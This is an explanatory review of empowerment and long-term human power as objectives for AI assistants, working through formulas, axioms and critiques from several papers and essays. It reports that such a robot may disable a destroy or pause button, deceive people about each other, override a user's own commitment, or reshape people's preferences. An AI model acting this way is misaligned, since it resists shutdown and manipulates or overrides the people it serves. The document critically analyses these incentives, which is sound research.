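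Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, do maximise empowerment, but for the agent itself, and they don't use language models. Their agent first learns a varied set of skills, then is rewarded for reaching states from which it can carry out many of them. In Crafter, a simplified survival game, agents learned to make tools and to build houses at night, when enemies appear. The researchers had to limit the measure to the objects the agent carried, because an agent rewarded for control over its own health might learn to lower its health. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* warns that an assistant trained to empower itself would become a general power-seeking agent, so collecting resources, which is useful in Crafter, could be harmful when an assistant and its user depend on the same resources.

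Other researchers train directly for the user's autonomy, without measuring influence. Manir and Oates (2026), in *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents*, score replies in supportive conversations with a formula that rewards helpfulness and support for autonomy and penalises dependency and coercion. Their system generates several replies and uses the formula to choose between them. It scored 0.25 higher than supervised fine-tuning and 0.07 higher than preference optimisation on that formula, which is partly to be expected because the system uses it to select replies. Someone also has to decide what counts as dependency and how much it matters, a problem that empowerment was supposed to avoid. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) calls for reward models that include empowerment as a training signal, after finding that a model trained on human preferences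 sometimes favoured responses that could disempower users.

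## What changes when power is defined by the goals a person can attain?

Empowerment assumes that a person makes perfect use of every option, so labelling two identical buttons or shortening an overwhelming menu doesn't raise it. Both changes do increase her power if power means her chance of getting what she is trying to get. Heitzig and Potham proposed a measure of this kind in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) and reworked it in 2026 with a fuller set of axioms. A robot that aims to increase this measure has good reasons to make itself easy to use, and also a reason to stop people from destroying it.

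The measure starts with one person's chance of reaching one goal. It then combines such chances across all her possible goals, all the people in the model, future moments and possible outcomes into one number for the robot to increase.

### From one goal to one person's power

A goal is a set of states in which the person has what she wants, such as every state in which she is at the east door. Her goal-attainment capability, C, is 1 if she is already in such a state and 0 if everything ends before she gets there. Otherwise it is

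C(now) = γ · average of C(next state)

The average assumes she acts as she would if she had this goal. For the east door, the average equals the value of her position when reaching the door earned a reward of 1, but the robot now calculates a capability for every goal she might have.

Six axioms support the formula. A person's capability to reach a goal can depend only on how likely each course of events is. It is 0 exactly when she has no chance of reaching the goal, 1 when she has already reached it, and less than 1 otherwise. It depends on her prospects one step ahead and rises smoothly as they improve. Whatever two situations have in common can't affect which of them is better. Other formulas also satisfy these axioms, and Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that they picked the simplest.

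Her individual power, I, combines the capabilities for all her possible goals:

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

The exponent ζ is larger than 1, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. With that value, four goals that she would reach half the time each add 4 × 0.5², or 1, to the sum, as much as one goal that she would reach for certain. The sum works as an effective number of goals. If she can choose between two goals and reach either for certain, the sum is 2 and her power is 1 bit.

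The table compares this sum with empowerment for someone who presses one button to open a door. It leaves out discounting and counts only the doors as goals.

| What she can control | Empowerment | Effective number of goals, ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two doors, reliable and labelled buttons | 1 bit | 2.00 |
| Two doors, buttons wrong 10% of the time | 0.53 bits | 1.62 |
| Two doors, reliable buttons without labels | 1 bit | 0.50 |
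| Two doors, labels swapped without her knowledge | 1 bit | 0 |
| Two doors with the 10% fault, plus a reliable third door | 1.29 bits | 2.62 |

Missing and misleading labels lower the new measure but don't affect empowerment. However, adding a third door still raises the new measure more than repairing the first two does, even if the person has no interest in the third.

That preference follows from neutrality, the axiom that every goal counts the same, so getting to a supply cupboard adds as much as getting out of the building. Under two other axioms, raising any capability raises power, and adding a goal she can't reach changes nothing. Another axiom repeats the rule about what two situations have in common. The formula raises C to a fixed exponent because delaying all her goals equally must never change which of two situations is better. It takes the logarithm so that the power from two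 unrelated activities can be added together.

The last axiom, reliability preference, makes ζ larger than 1. Under this axiom, power increases when some capability moves from a goal a person is less likely to reach to one she is more likely to reach. With ζ = 2, capabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a sum of 0.50, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.82. A robot could therefore increase the sum by making an easy goal easier at the expense of a hard one, which is bad for her if she wants the hard one.

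Heitzig and Potham's main argument for ζ = 2 is symmetry. Someone who can choose any of k outcomes has log₂ k bits of power. If chance picks the outcome whatever she does, ζ = 2 gives her −log₂ k bits. But elsewhere they require every state to belong to some goal, which weakens the argument. Her present state then always counts as one goal attained, so her power can't be negative.

Ruiz-Serra, Heitzig and colleagues proved that individual power sets a minimum for empowerment if no two goals overlap. If a person can attain many different goals, her actions must have many different effects. But her actions can have many different effects without helping her attain her goals. In their example, a board of irrelevant switches gives a person more empowerment than control of the routes to her goals. The switches leave every capability at 0, while control of the routes raises every capability to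 1.

### Combining people, time and risk

To combine people, Heitzig and Potham use

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ·I)

where the sum runs over everyone in the model. With ξ = 1, two people with 2 bits each give P = 1.0. If one has 1 bit and the other 3, the total is the same but P is 0.68. If the first stays at 1 bit and the second gains without limit, P approaches 1.0 but never exceeds it.

The axioms behind this formula require it to treat everyone alike and P to rise whenever power is transferred from a more powerful person to a less powerful one without reversing their order. They also require P to stay the same when an all-powerful person is added. The axioms determine the shape of the formula but not ξ, which sets how strongly the formula protects people with little power.

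Taking away someone's last choice between two options reduces her power from 1 bit to 0. With ξ = 1, no gain for one other person who also had 1 bit can offset this loss, but raising two such people to slightly more than 2 bits each can. Heitzig and Potham prove that gains for k such people can't offset the loss if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. To protect one person's last choice against gains for a million others, ξ would have to be about 20, and P would then depend almost entirely on the people with the least power.

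Their model also assumes a fixed list of people. If the list could change, every new person who wasn't all-powerful would lower P. Adding a third person with 2 bits would lower it from 1.0 to 0.42, even though nobody had lost anything. Heitzig and Potham expect population-ethics problems when the method covers very large groups, and this would be one of them.

Two more steps produce long-term power, L:

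L = −log₂ E[ (Σ γᵣᵗ · 2^(−η·Pₜ))^ρ ]

Here Pₜ is the power of the whole group t steps from now, γᵣ is the robot's discount factor, and E is the average over the ways events could unfold. The formula gives higher scores to steady and predictable power. With η = 1 and no discounting, two moments at P = 1 score 0, while a moment at 0 followed by one at 2 scores −0.32. With ρ = 1 and a single moment left, a certain P of 2 scores 2, while a coin toss between 1 and 3 scores 1.68.

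The axioms don't require this, since at both steps they also allow formulas that are indifferent to variation or favour it. Heitzig and Potham choose the cautious versions because they want the robot to avoid sacrificing one period for another and to reduce uncertainty. Choosing the sizes of η, ρ and γᵣ is also a value judgement.

The robot then favours actions that lead to more long-term human power, without always taking the best one. The probability of an action is proportional to 2^(βᵣ·Q), where Q is the long-term power it leads to, adjusted for risk. In a 2025 simulation, βᵣ was 5, so an action whose Q was 1 bit higher was 32 times as likely. Heitzig and Potham avoid full maximisation because their measure almost certainly misses some aspects of power, and maximising it fully could push those aspects to harmful extremes.

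The restraint works only for small differences. If an error in the measure makes a harmful action look 10 bits better than the alternative, the robot will take it practically every time. The restraint can also keep the robot from taking the best action. If that action competes with 100 others that are each 1 bit worse, the robot takes it only 24 per cent of the time.

### Menus, confirmations and promises

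Heitzig and Potham derive several behaviours from simple models. In the model of a menu, the robot offers one person k options, each of which attains a different goal. She is Boltzmann-rational, so she picks the option she wants with probability e^β / (e^β + k − 1). More options mean more attainable goals but also more mistakes. Her power is greatest at

k ≈ (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

which is about 6 for β = 2 and ζ = 2. With 6 options, the effective number of goals is 2.13. With 2 options it is 1.55, and with 20 it is 1.57. The result is proved for this model, but the best menu isn't necessarily the one she would prefer. With 6 options, she gets what she wants only 60 per cent of the time. If what she wants is on a menu of 2, she gets it 88 per cent of the time.

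In the model of confirmation, a person wants the robot to do either A or B and gives the wrong answer with probability ε each time. The robot obeys once she has given the same answer k times in a row, and any inconsistency sends them back to the start. Her capability for either goal is

C = γᵏ·(1 − ε)ᵏ / (1 − γᵏ·(1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ − εᵏ))

With γ = 0.99 and a 10 per cent error rate, this is 0.891 if the robot obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks for one confirmation and 0.958 if it asks for two. One confirmation is best, though the 2025 version reported that two was best for the same values.

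| Her error rate | Best number of confirmations |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0 |
| 10% | 1 |
| 30% | 2 |
| 49% | 0 |

At 49 per cent, she mistakenly rejects so many correct orders that asking again wastes more time than it saves. Heitzig and Potham derived the formula exactly but had to use numerical methods to find the best number. They also assumed that the robot considers only her power at the moment it sets the rule.

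A robot also gains by making binding promises. The proof assumes that a perfectly rational person doesn't know what the robot will do, and that the robot can commit in advance to any fixed policy. If it commits to what it would have done anyway, its behaviour doesn't change, but her expectations become correct, so she can pursue any goal at least as well as before. Every level of the measure rises with her capabilities, so the promise can't lower long-term power and will usually raise it. Labels on the two buttons are a promise of this kind, and in the earlier table they raise the effective number of goals from 0.50 to 2.

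If the robot has fewer buttons than the person has goals, it should choose the set of behaviours that best covers those goals. Heitzig and Potham suggest a method similar to k-means clustering. The robot would divide the goals into one group per button, find the best behaviour for each group, move each goal to the button that serves it best, and repeat.

### Pause and destroy buttons

Heitzig and Potham also ask whether the robot would let someone stop it. In their model, a person has y bits of power while the robot is active and x bits while it isn't. A pause button lets her stop and restart the robot, and a destroy button stops it permanently. Each working button adds 1 bit, because she can press it or leave it alone. The robot can disable the buttons while it is active. It expects that, whenever she can, she will pause it with probability p and destroy it with probability q.

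They conclude that the robot will usually disable the destroy button but leave the pause button working, unless p, q or the value of its help is too large. The person loses the robot's help only temporarily if it is paused, but permanently if it is destroyed.

Their proof has a problem, though. It scores each moment by I^(−ξη), while their general formula uses 2^(−ξη·I), which penalises a loss of power much more heavily. Under the general formula with ξη = 1, a lower score is better, and disabling both buttons scores 2^(−y) per step. Leaving the pause button on scores 2^(−(y+1)) while the robot is active and 2^(−(x+1)) during a pause. Weighting these by how often each occurs shows that the robot prefers to leave the pause button on only if

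γᵣ·p < 1 / (2^d − 1)

where d = y − x is the value of its help in bits. If its help doubles the number of goals she can attain, d is 1 and the condition always holds. If its help multiplies that number by eight, d is 3, and the robot allows a pause only if p is below about 14 per cent. If d is 10, the limit is about 0.1 per cent. So the claim that the robot usually allows a pause holds for a modestly useful robot but not for one that people depend on heavily.

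The conditions for the destroy button are stricter still. Suppose the robot's help is worth 1 bit, γᵣ is 0.99, and the person almost never pauses the robot. The robot then leaves the destroy button working only if it expects the button to be pressed less than about once every 600 steps.

Jeon and colleagues treated switching a robot off as evidence about what the person wants. This robot can't learn that from the off button because it has no beliefs about her current goals. It treats destroying the robot as one possible goal and weighs it against the others she could attain with the robot's help. The robot may therefore disable the button, leaving her unable to switch it off if she decides it is dangerous.

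Heitzig and Potham suggest making the robot plan as if, at every step, it had a small chance of breaking down or starting to reduce people's power. This should discourage the robot from making people dependent on it. If people kept more power without the robot, d would be smaller, so the robot would also have less reason to prevent a pause.

### Conjectured behaviours

Heitzig and Potham expect other behaviours that they haven't analysed formally. The robot should follow social norms that help people reach their goals, because people plan assuming that others will follow those norms. It should usually divide resources equally. For example, if each unit of a resource is worth 1 bit and two people share four units, an equal split gives the P of 1.0 calculated above, and a split of one and three gives 0.68. But if power rises steeply enough with resources, the robot might give everything to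 one person. It should also be reluctant to provide dangerous tools if it expects people to harm themselves with them, and even more reluctant if people might harm others.

They also describe less welcome incentives. A robot that does research to help people might make discoveries that only it can understand and use, so it would gain more power than people do. The measure does not penalize the robot for gaining power, as long as people's power also rises.

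The robot might also mislead people about each other. Suppose two people share a well that runs dry if either takes too much, and each takes too much when she expects the other to. A robot that falsely convinces each of them that the other will hold back could increase the power of both. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for any gap between what people believe about each other's behaviour and what the robot predicts. They say it isn't clear that such effects are undesirable, because the robot would cause them only when doing so increases human power overall. But a false belief doesn't in itself lower measured power, so the measure can't be used to decide whether the deception is acceptable.

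The evidence from simulations is slight. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham trained a robot in a small grid where a locked door separated a simulated human from her goal. Every open cell counted as a possible goal. The robot first learned how a human would act for each goal, then learned its own policy. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. This shows the objective can produce a useful sequence of steps, but the simulation had only one human, so it doesn't test how the objective handles conflicts between people. Heitzig and Potham also didn't compare the robot with one that maximises empowerment, which would have a reason to open the door too.

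### Does a model of behaviour bring the inference problem back?

The robot doesn't need to know a person's current goal, but it does need a model of how the world works, a set of possible goals, and a model of how people act when they have each goal. Heitzig and Potham calculate their measure by working backwards from the end of every possible course of events, which is feasible only in small environments. In 2026, they announced a companion paper on estimating the measure at larger scale, but it doesn't seem to have appeared yet.

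The set of goals largely determines what the robot does. If it includes every arrangement of the ten indicator lights, the lights would outweigh the three exits, as with empowerment, because they account for 1,024 goals and the exits for only three. Splitting one goal into several has a similar effect. If the set lists four spots behind the east door as separate goals but only one behind the west door, the robot has more reason to clear the way east.

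Heitzig and Potham suggest deriving goals from what language models have learned about people in general, which wouldn't require data about a particular person. They also consider treating every possible state as a goal, which avoids having to write a list. But which goals count most then depends on the level of detail in the world model, and a model that tracked the lights would again give them extra weight. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a robot with any influence over the choice of goals could game it.

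The model of how people act for each goal still has to be inferred. Armstrong and Mindermann called such a model a planner and showed that behaviour alone can't reveal it.

In their cake-buyer example, the robot considers two goals the man might have, eating cake and avoiding it. If he acts sensibly, he can attain either one, so the effective number of goals is 2. If he is self-defeating, he buys cake when he wants to avoid it and avoids it when he wants it, so the number is 0. If he buys cake whatever his goal, the number is 1. His purchases are consistent with all three possibilities. If the robot mistook a sensible buyer for a self-defeating one, it could appear to give him full power by swapping the results of his choices, so that buying cake got him none, and he would always get the opposite of what he wanted.

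Milder errors in β also matter. Suppose a person's β is 2 but the robot assumes 3. The menu it considers best grows from 6 options to 19, and her chance of getting what she wants falls from 60 to 29 per cent. At the fork in the storeroom, a wrong β made the robot too confident about one destination, whereas here it reduces her chance of reaching each goal on the menu.

The problem is still easier in some ways than inferring a person's reward. Researchers can ask volunteers to pursue assigned goals and check how well the model predicts their success. They can also learn from many people instead of inferring one person's wishes from a few actions. And the robot can't get stuck on one wrong guess about what the person currently wants. But researchers have to assume that people pursue their own goals much as volunteers pursue assigned ones, and the model also has to cover goals that nobody in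 the data pursued. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that their guarantees apply to real people only as far as the model of behaviour is accurate.

The model can also be deliberately unrealistic. In the 2025 version, the robot assumed that people expect the worst from any action it hasn't promised to avoid. Heitzig and Potham chose this assumption to encourage the robot to make promises. Exaggerating people's fears may make the robot more considerate, but it also makes its estimates of people's power less accurate.

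### Adding a guess about the person's goals

Heitzig and Potham also propose a hybrid between their approach and an assistance game. Instead of counting every goal equally, the robot gives each one a weight w that reflects how likely the person is to have it:

I = log₂ Σ w·C^ζ

The weights start out equal and change as the robot observes her. Suppose the robot has time to unlock either the east door or both the west and north doors. With equal weights, unlocking two doors scores 0.67 and unlocking one scores 0.33, so it unlocks two. If her behaviour raises the east door's weight to 92 per cent, unlocking that door scores 0.92 and unlocking the other two scores 0.08. The robot switches to the east door once that door's weight passes 50 per cent.

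Heitzig and Potham would let the robot forget as well as learn. If it learns quickly and forgets slowly, it behaves like an assistant that infers the person's goal. If it learns slowly or forgets quickly, the weights on her possible goals stay close to equal and it keeps more of her options open. This gives a formula for the combination that Du and colleagues suggested, though Heitzig and Potham haven't tested it.

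The hybrid also brings back some of the problems of goal inference. The weights depend on how the robot interprets her behaviour, so a wrong planner now distorts both the weights and the capabilities. The hybrid can also directly reward the robot for changing what she wants, which the original measure does not. If the robot scores future situations by the weights it will have then, it can gain by steering her towards goals that are easy to attain.

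Another option in the 2026 paper keeps the two objectives separate. The robot infers and serves one person's goals, but it may take an action only if long-term human power is then expected to be at least as high as if power stayed at its present level forever. Changing the person's goals would not raise the robot's score on the power measure, though it might still raise its score on the inferred goals. Heitzig and Potham warn that such a limit could be impossible to satisfy. If a drought is about to reduce everyone's power whatever the robot does, no action is permissible, and the robot needs another rule for choosing how to help.

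## When does more ability give a person more of what they want?

More ability helps people on average when they want different things and their options lead to things they might want. It can leave a particular person worse off if she has one clear goal, has no use for the extra options, or wants to commit to something and give up the alternatives.

### One room or four doors

Suppose a woman wants to reach one of four rooms. One assistant takes her to room A whatever she does. Another gives her a door to each room, but each door works only 80 per cent of the time and otherwise leaves her where she is. She has time for one attempt.

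With the first assistant, her choice makes no difference, so her empowerment is 0 bits. With the second, if the door works, her final position shows which of the four doors she chose, which is worth 2 bits. If the door doesn't work, her final position shows nothing about her choice. Her empowerment is therefore 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 bits.

| | Always taken to room A | Four doors that work 80% of the time |
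|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 0 bits | 1.6 bits |
| Chance of success if she wants room A | 100% | 80% |
| Average chance of success if she is equally likely to want any room | 25% | 80% |

An assistant that maximises empowerment would offer her the doors. That is the better choice if she is equally likely to want any room, but taking her to room A is better if there is more than an 80 per cent chance that she wants it. Empowerment does not depend on that chance. An assistant that infers goals would estimate it, but a wrong assumption about β could make the estimate inaccurate.

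Effective empowerment doesn't solve the problem. A woman who always wants room A always tries the same door, so her effective empowerment is 0 bits with either assistant.

### A theorem about influence and reward

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* states a theorem that connects effective empowerment to reward:

√E ≤ (β/e)·J

E is the person's effective empowerment, added up over time as in the contrastive method but calculated with natural logarithms. J is her total reward, averaged over the goals she might have, on a scale with a maximum of 1. β is how reliably she chooses, and e is about 2.72. The inequality sets a minimum for J. With β = 10, that minimum would be 0.27 if E were 1 and 0.54 if E were 4.

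The theorem has four assumptions:

- The person is Boltzmann-rational and takes the robot's behaviour into account.
- Her possible goals are spread evenly. Her reward function divides a fixed total among all the states of the world, and every division is equally likely.
- Some combination of her behaviour and the robot's could reach every state.
- The horizon is long enough, meaning that γ is close enough to 1.

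The assumption about goals describes someone with no strong preference for any one state. With 1,000 states, even her favourite would account for only about 0.75 per cent of the total on average. A woman who only wants to reach room A would be very unusual under this assumption. Myers and colleagues say the argument also works for other distributions of goals, but the objective then needs a correction that favours the states people are more likely to value. Engineers would have to know which states those are.

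The proof also assumes that the far future doesn't depend on what the person does now. That may be reasonable for someone who walks back and forth between rooms, but it excludes permanent choices.

Even if the inequality holds, it concerns an average over possible goals, so it doesn't rule out an assistant serving a particular person's goal badly. It also gives only a minimum for that average, so the theorem doesn't show that maximising empowerment maximises reward. Suppose one assistant's empowerment score guarantees an average reward of at least 0.3 and people actually get 0.4, while another's guarantees at least 0.2 and people get 0.6. An assistant trained to maximise effective empowerment would behave like the first, although people do better with the second.

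The inequality also appears to fail in a simple case. Suppose a woman chooses at each step which of two rooms to be in next, and always gets there. Let β be 1 and γ be 0.99. To keep total reward between 0 and 1, the theorem multiplies the reward at each step by 1 − γ. One step in the worse room then lowers her total reward by at most 0.01, so she chooses almost at random. The theorem measures reward relative to the average state, and by that measure she earns only about 0.0008. The right side of the inequality is then about 0.0003, but the left side is about 0.07, because her choices still determine where she goes next.

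Moving γ closer to 1 makes the left side even larger relative to the right. The proof compares the two sides only in the limit as γ approaches 1, and here both limits are zero, so the comparison doesn't establish the inequality for any actual horizon. The inequality fails in this example because effective empowerment counts the influence of random choices, which don't help her get what she wants.

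### How much outcomes reveal about goals

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues separate influence that comes from pursuing a goal from influence that doesn't. They use a quantity called goal revelation, which is how much an observer who sees what happens learns about the goal the person was pursuing:

I(G; ξ) = H(G) − H(G | ξ)

Here G is her goal, one of N candidates, and ξ is the sequence of states over a fixed number of steps. If she is equally likely to want any of the four rooms, an observer starts with 2 bits of uncertainty. The observer learns her goal if the door works and nothing if it doesn't, so goal revelation is 1.6 bits. If she behaves the same way whatever she wants, goal revelation is 0.

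Their main theorem puts four quantities in order:

B ≤ goal revelation ≤ effective empowerment ≤ empowerment

In this version, effective empowerment is the information her actual actions carry about the whole path. Goal revelation can't exceed effective empowerment, because her goal affects the world only through her actions. Effective empowerment can't exceed empowerment, because empowerment is a maximum over policies and her actual behaviour is one of them.

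The minimum, B, comes from the individual power that Heitzig and Potham defined. If different goals need different outcomes and she usually gets what she pursues, an observer can usually guess her goal from the outcome. A standard result called Fano's inequality turns the error rate of such guesses into a limit on the remaining uncertainty:

B = log₂ N − h(ε) − ε·log₂(N − 1), where ε = 1 − 2^I / N

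I is her individual power, and h(ε) is the uncertainty, in bits, of an event with probability ε. If ε is larger than the error rate of random guessing, B is 0. For the four doors with ζ = 1, the effective number of goals is 4 × 0.8, or 3.2, so ε is 0.2 and B is 0.96 bits. With Heitzig and Potham's suggested ζ of 2, B is 0.49 bits. The minimum, B, rises with her power and reaches log₂ N when she can attain every goal with certainty.

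This minimum holds only if every goal is equally likely, no path fulfils two goals, and no goal is fulfilled at the start. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues can meet the second condition by counting only the first goal that a person reaches. But if the kitchen and the exit are both goals, a woman who passes through the kitchen on her way to the exit then counts as failing to reach the exit. The theorem also assumes that everyone sees the full state.

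A high value at one point in the chain does not guarantee a high value further down. The table, which uses ζ = 1, shows this for a woman who is equally likely to want any of the four rooms and pursues her goal without randomness.

| What the assistant provides | Empowerment | Goal revelation | B | Average chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery to room A | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 25% |
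| Four doors that work 80% of the time | 1.6 bits | 1.6 bits | 0.96 bits | 80% |
| The same doors, each leading to a wrong room without her knowledge | 1.6 bits | 1.6 bits | 0 bits | 0% |
| A reliable dial with 16 settings, with every door locked | 4 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0% |

The dial works like the board of irrelevant switches, which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues analyse for any number of switches and goals. Over T steps, a board of m switches provides T·log₂(m + 1) bits of empowerment, and routes to N goals provide log₂(NT + 1) bits. The board always provides more if it has at least N + 1 switches. With seven switches and four goals, the difference grows from about 5.3 bits over three steps to 24.6 bits over ten. Looking further ahead, which often helped in earlier experiments, makes this error worse.

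The misdirected doors illustrate another general result. If every goal is equally likely, changing which outcome follows from pursuing which goal never changes goal revelation. If pursuing one goal also never led to another before the change, her capability drops to zero for every goal whose pursuit now leads to a different outcome. So no formula based on goal revelation alone can guarantee that people get anything they want.

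The proofs use constructed examples, so they don't show how often such failures happen. The researchers also generated 50,000 random situations that excluded both failures. Even without them, the minimum guaranteed by individual power averaged only 0.27 bits, while goal revelation averaged 0.50 bits. When the researchers compared 50 situations at a time, the same situation ranked highest on both measures in 42 per cent of cases. The disagreements were usually mild, since the situation with the highest minimum was on average at the 96th percentile for goal revelation. But agreement fell as the numbers of actions and outcomes grew.

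Goal revelation can also be low when a person has all the ability she needs. Suppose she has four equally likely goals, two that she can fulfil by going to the kitchen and two by going to the office. She always succeeds, but her route reveals only 1 of the 2 bits needed to identify her goal. If a hundred goals led to only two kinds of behaviour, an observer could still learn at most 1 bit.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give a second minimum that allows goals to overlap like this:

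goal revelation ≥ p·log₂(p/q) + (1 − p)·log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Here p is how often people achieve the goal they pursue, and q is how often the outcome would fulfil a goal picked at random. For the four doors, p is 0.8 and q is 0.2, so the minimum is 1.2 bits. If people always ended up in a room other than the one they wanted, the minimum would still be 0.42 bits, so a developer would also have to check that p is larger than q.

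Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest estimating this minimum from records of a deployed system, to monitor how much power its users keep. The estimate requires knowing which goal each user was pursuing. A developer who knows this could also track the success rate p directly, which is easier to interpret. Comparing p with q is still useful because it shows whether people succeed more often than they would by chance. The researchers warn that training a system on the measurement would corrupt the measurement, and they don't claim that any of the three measures is a safe objective by itself.

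According to the paper, the language model Claude did the derivations and wrote the code under one author's direction. The central proofs are short and use standard results from information theory, so readers can check them without relying on Claude.

### Commitments that close options

So far, the woman has wanted to reach a room, but people also want things that limit what they can do afterwards. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that has a child and then has far fewer choices of where to go on holiday. Nobody would want an assistant to discourage them from having children for that reason.

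Suppose a couple could take any of eight holidays, but only two would be practical with a child. If engineers count only holidays as outcomes, having a child reduces the couple's empowerment from 3 bits to 1. Counting the child as an outcome too doesn't necessarily prevent a drop. In Heitzig and Potham's measure, the effective number of goals is 9 while the couple can attain all nine. Once they have a child, it falls to 3, because they have attained one goal and can still attain only two others.

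Suppose the assistant also learns that the couple want a child far more than any holiday, and gives the child a weight of 92 per cent and each holiday 1 per cent. Without discounting, the weighted sum is 1 before they have the child and 0.94 afterwards. Waiting still scores higher because the measure gives the same credit for being able to have a child as for having one. The assistant therefore has no incentive to help them have a child as long as the option stays open.

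Discounting can change this. If every unattained goal is one step away and γ is 0.9, each has a capability of 0.9, or 0.81 after squaring. The weighted score is then 0.81 before the child and about 0.94 afterwards, so the assistant would favour having one. But it would do so only because it already knows how much the couple want a child. With equal weights, the score still falls, from 7.29 to 2.62, so the assistant needs the kind of information about their wishes that this approach was meant to do without.

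One reply is that commitments also create options. Having a child makes possible experiences that only parents have, and a score with a long enough horizon might count them. But whether parenthood then raises or lowers the couple's score depends on how finely engineers divide family life and travel into separate options, which seems a poor basis for advice about having children.

People make some commitments in order to remove an option. In the example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asked her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Obeying her would leave her with fewer options later, so an assistant that maximises her options has a reason to ignore her original request, even if she never changes her mind about it.

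In the early simulations, a smaller bonus or a longer horizon stopped assistants from hovering over the landing site or blocking the way to the apple. But a longer horizon can worsen the conflict over having a child, because the loss of options may last for decades.

### Is empowerment almost enough?

In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Jacob Cannell (2022) argued that an AI far more capable than people could serve them well mainly by empowering them. His argument rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that most long-term goals require much the same means, such as knowledge, wealth, health and influence. If so, the AI can provide these means without a detailed model of anyone's values, and each person can decide what to use them for.

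Cannell also argued that a capable AI will need to estimate its own empowerment and model people. An AI that empowers others would then differ from a selfish one mainly in whose empowerment it maximises. He concluded that nearly all technical objections to a human-empowering AI also apply to a self-empowering one.

Published comments under the essay dispute the inference that people who need the same means should follow the same plans. One commenter argued that such an AI would want people to accumulate resources and never spend them. Suppose a woman's savings grow by 5 per cent a year, and she values money in proportion to what she spends. If her yearly discount factor is 0.9, a pound saved for a year is worth 1.05 × 0.9, or about 0.95, so she should spend it now. With a factor of 0.99, the saved pound is worth about 1.04. The same is true every year, so an assistant that used 0.99 would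 never recommend spending. Patient people with different goals may all begin by saving, but saving is useful to them only if they eventually spend the money.

Cannell accepted that empowerment favours saving. He suggested matching the AI's discount factor to the person's, or learning her short-term values and using empowerment only for the long term. He expects short-term values to be easier to learn, but gives no evidence for this. Using empowerment for the long term also doesn't help the couple who want a child, because having a child is a long-term goal that closes options.

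His comparison with selfish AI is weaker here too. An AI with a goal of its own can stop gathering resources once using them would serve that goal, but if an AI only empowers someone else, its objective doesn't specify when she has enough.

Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, argued that an AI whose only goal is for a person to be powerful has an incentive to make her want power for its own sake, since she might otherwise use up her power. Cannell replied that the AI would have no incentive to change her long-term values, although it might have one to change her discount factor. It would also have to preserve her identity, because otherwise it would be empowering someone else.

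A person's values don't appear in the formula for empowerment, as Cannell rightly says, but they affect what she does with her resources, and so how much empowerment she will have later. Changing only her discount factor is also a large change. In the savings example, moving it from 0.9 to 0.99 turns someone who spends now into someone who never spends. Steiner added that preserving identity is only a constraint, so the AI could still change whatever its definition of identity leaves out.

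Cannell accepted some of these consequences in the essay. He expected the AI to eventually try to change some aspects of people's minds, and he thought such changes would probably be in their long-term interest. He also wrote that an AI that empowers a narrow group may try to end reproduction, though he thought this less likely if it served humanity as a whole. He expected reproduction to matter less anyway once people could exist as software. For someone who wants a child now, this supports the objection more than it answers it.

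Another exchange was about a person who decides, after 500 years, that she no longer wants to live. Cannell agreed that an empowering AI would try to prevent her death, but he argued that any well-aligned AI would do the same, because other possible versions of her, and most other people, would prefer that she live. This argument depends on what she would want under better circumstances, so an AI could act on it only by estimating her values, which empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary.

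One commenter objected to the formula itself by imagining an AI that forces a person to sit in front of a machine that encrypts her actions and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. Her actions would determine an enormous number of outcomes, but, as with the misdirected doors, she couldn't choose the ones she wanted.

In a related case from Cannell's essay, some sequence of keystrokes would give anyone control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, but nobody can work out what it is. He suggests counting only the outcomes that an agent could realistically reach given the limits on what it can compute, which would rule out the encryption machine. The AI would also need a model of what a person can work out and do, much as Heitzig and Potham's measure needs a model of human behaviour.

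*Reaction to “Empowerment is (almost) All We Need”* (2023) proposes that an AI should instead maximise the long-run diversity of states in the universe. The essay argues that uncertainty about what serves diversity would leave people free to make choices that look inefficient, such as retreating to the mountains. It measures diversity by difference in meaning, so a cat is closer to a dog than to a chair. Someone still has to define that measure, much as engineers have to choose which outcomes count towards empowerment.

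In a reply to that proposal, Cannell stated his claim more precisely. If a person's total reward is a discounted sum over time, empowerment becomes a perfect approximation to it only as the discount factor approaches 1. He referred to theorems that support this but didn't name them. He also accepted three problems. First, people care about others, so maximising one person's power is wrong even for her. For example, a woman who gives her savings to her sister loses options by doing what she wants. Second, people discount the future, so the approximation can fail in the short term. Third, it isn't clear how an AI should combine the interests of many people. Cannell suggested empowering every agent in the world, weighted roughly by the evidence that it is an agent, but he didn't work out how to do this.

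## What happens to people the assistant does not serve?

An assistant rewarded only for increasing its user's options can reduce other people's. Suppose a robot assists a woman in a storeroom, and a man also works there, at the far end of a narrow corridor. The robot pushes a crate away from the woman and leaves it at the entrance to the corridor. Its reward rises because she can now reach several new places, even though the man can't get out.

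*When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) showed in simulations that assistants trained to empower one person can disempower others. The revised version, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025), adds a theorem and hundreds of test layouts. It also gives the example of a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms, so the rest of the team struggles to find a time and place to work together.

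### Measuring a bystander's loss

A bystander is someone affected by an assistant that serves another person. Yang and colleagues compare his effective empowerment, E, under two assistants, the trained one and a reference assistant that acts in the same place. They measure E at each step, over his next few actions. Bystander disempowerment is then

D = (sum of γᵗ·E with the reference assistant) − (sum of γᵗ·E with the trained assistant)

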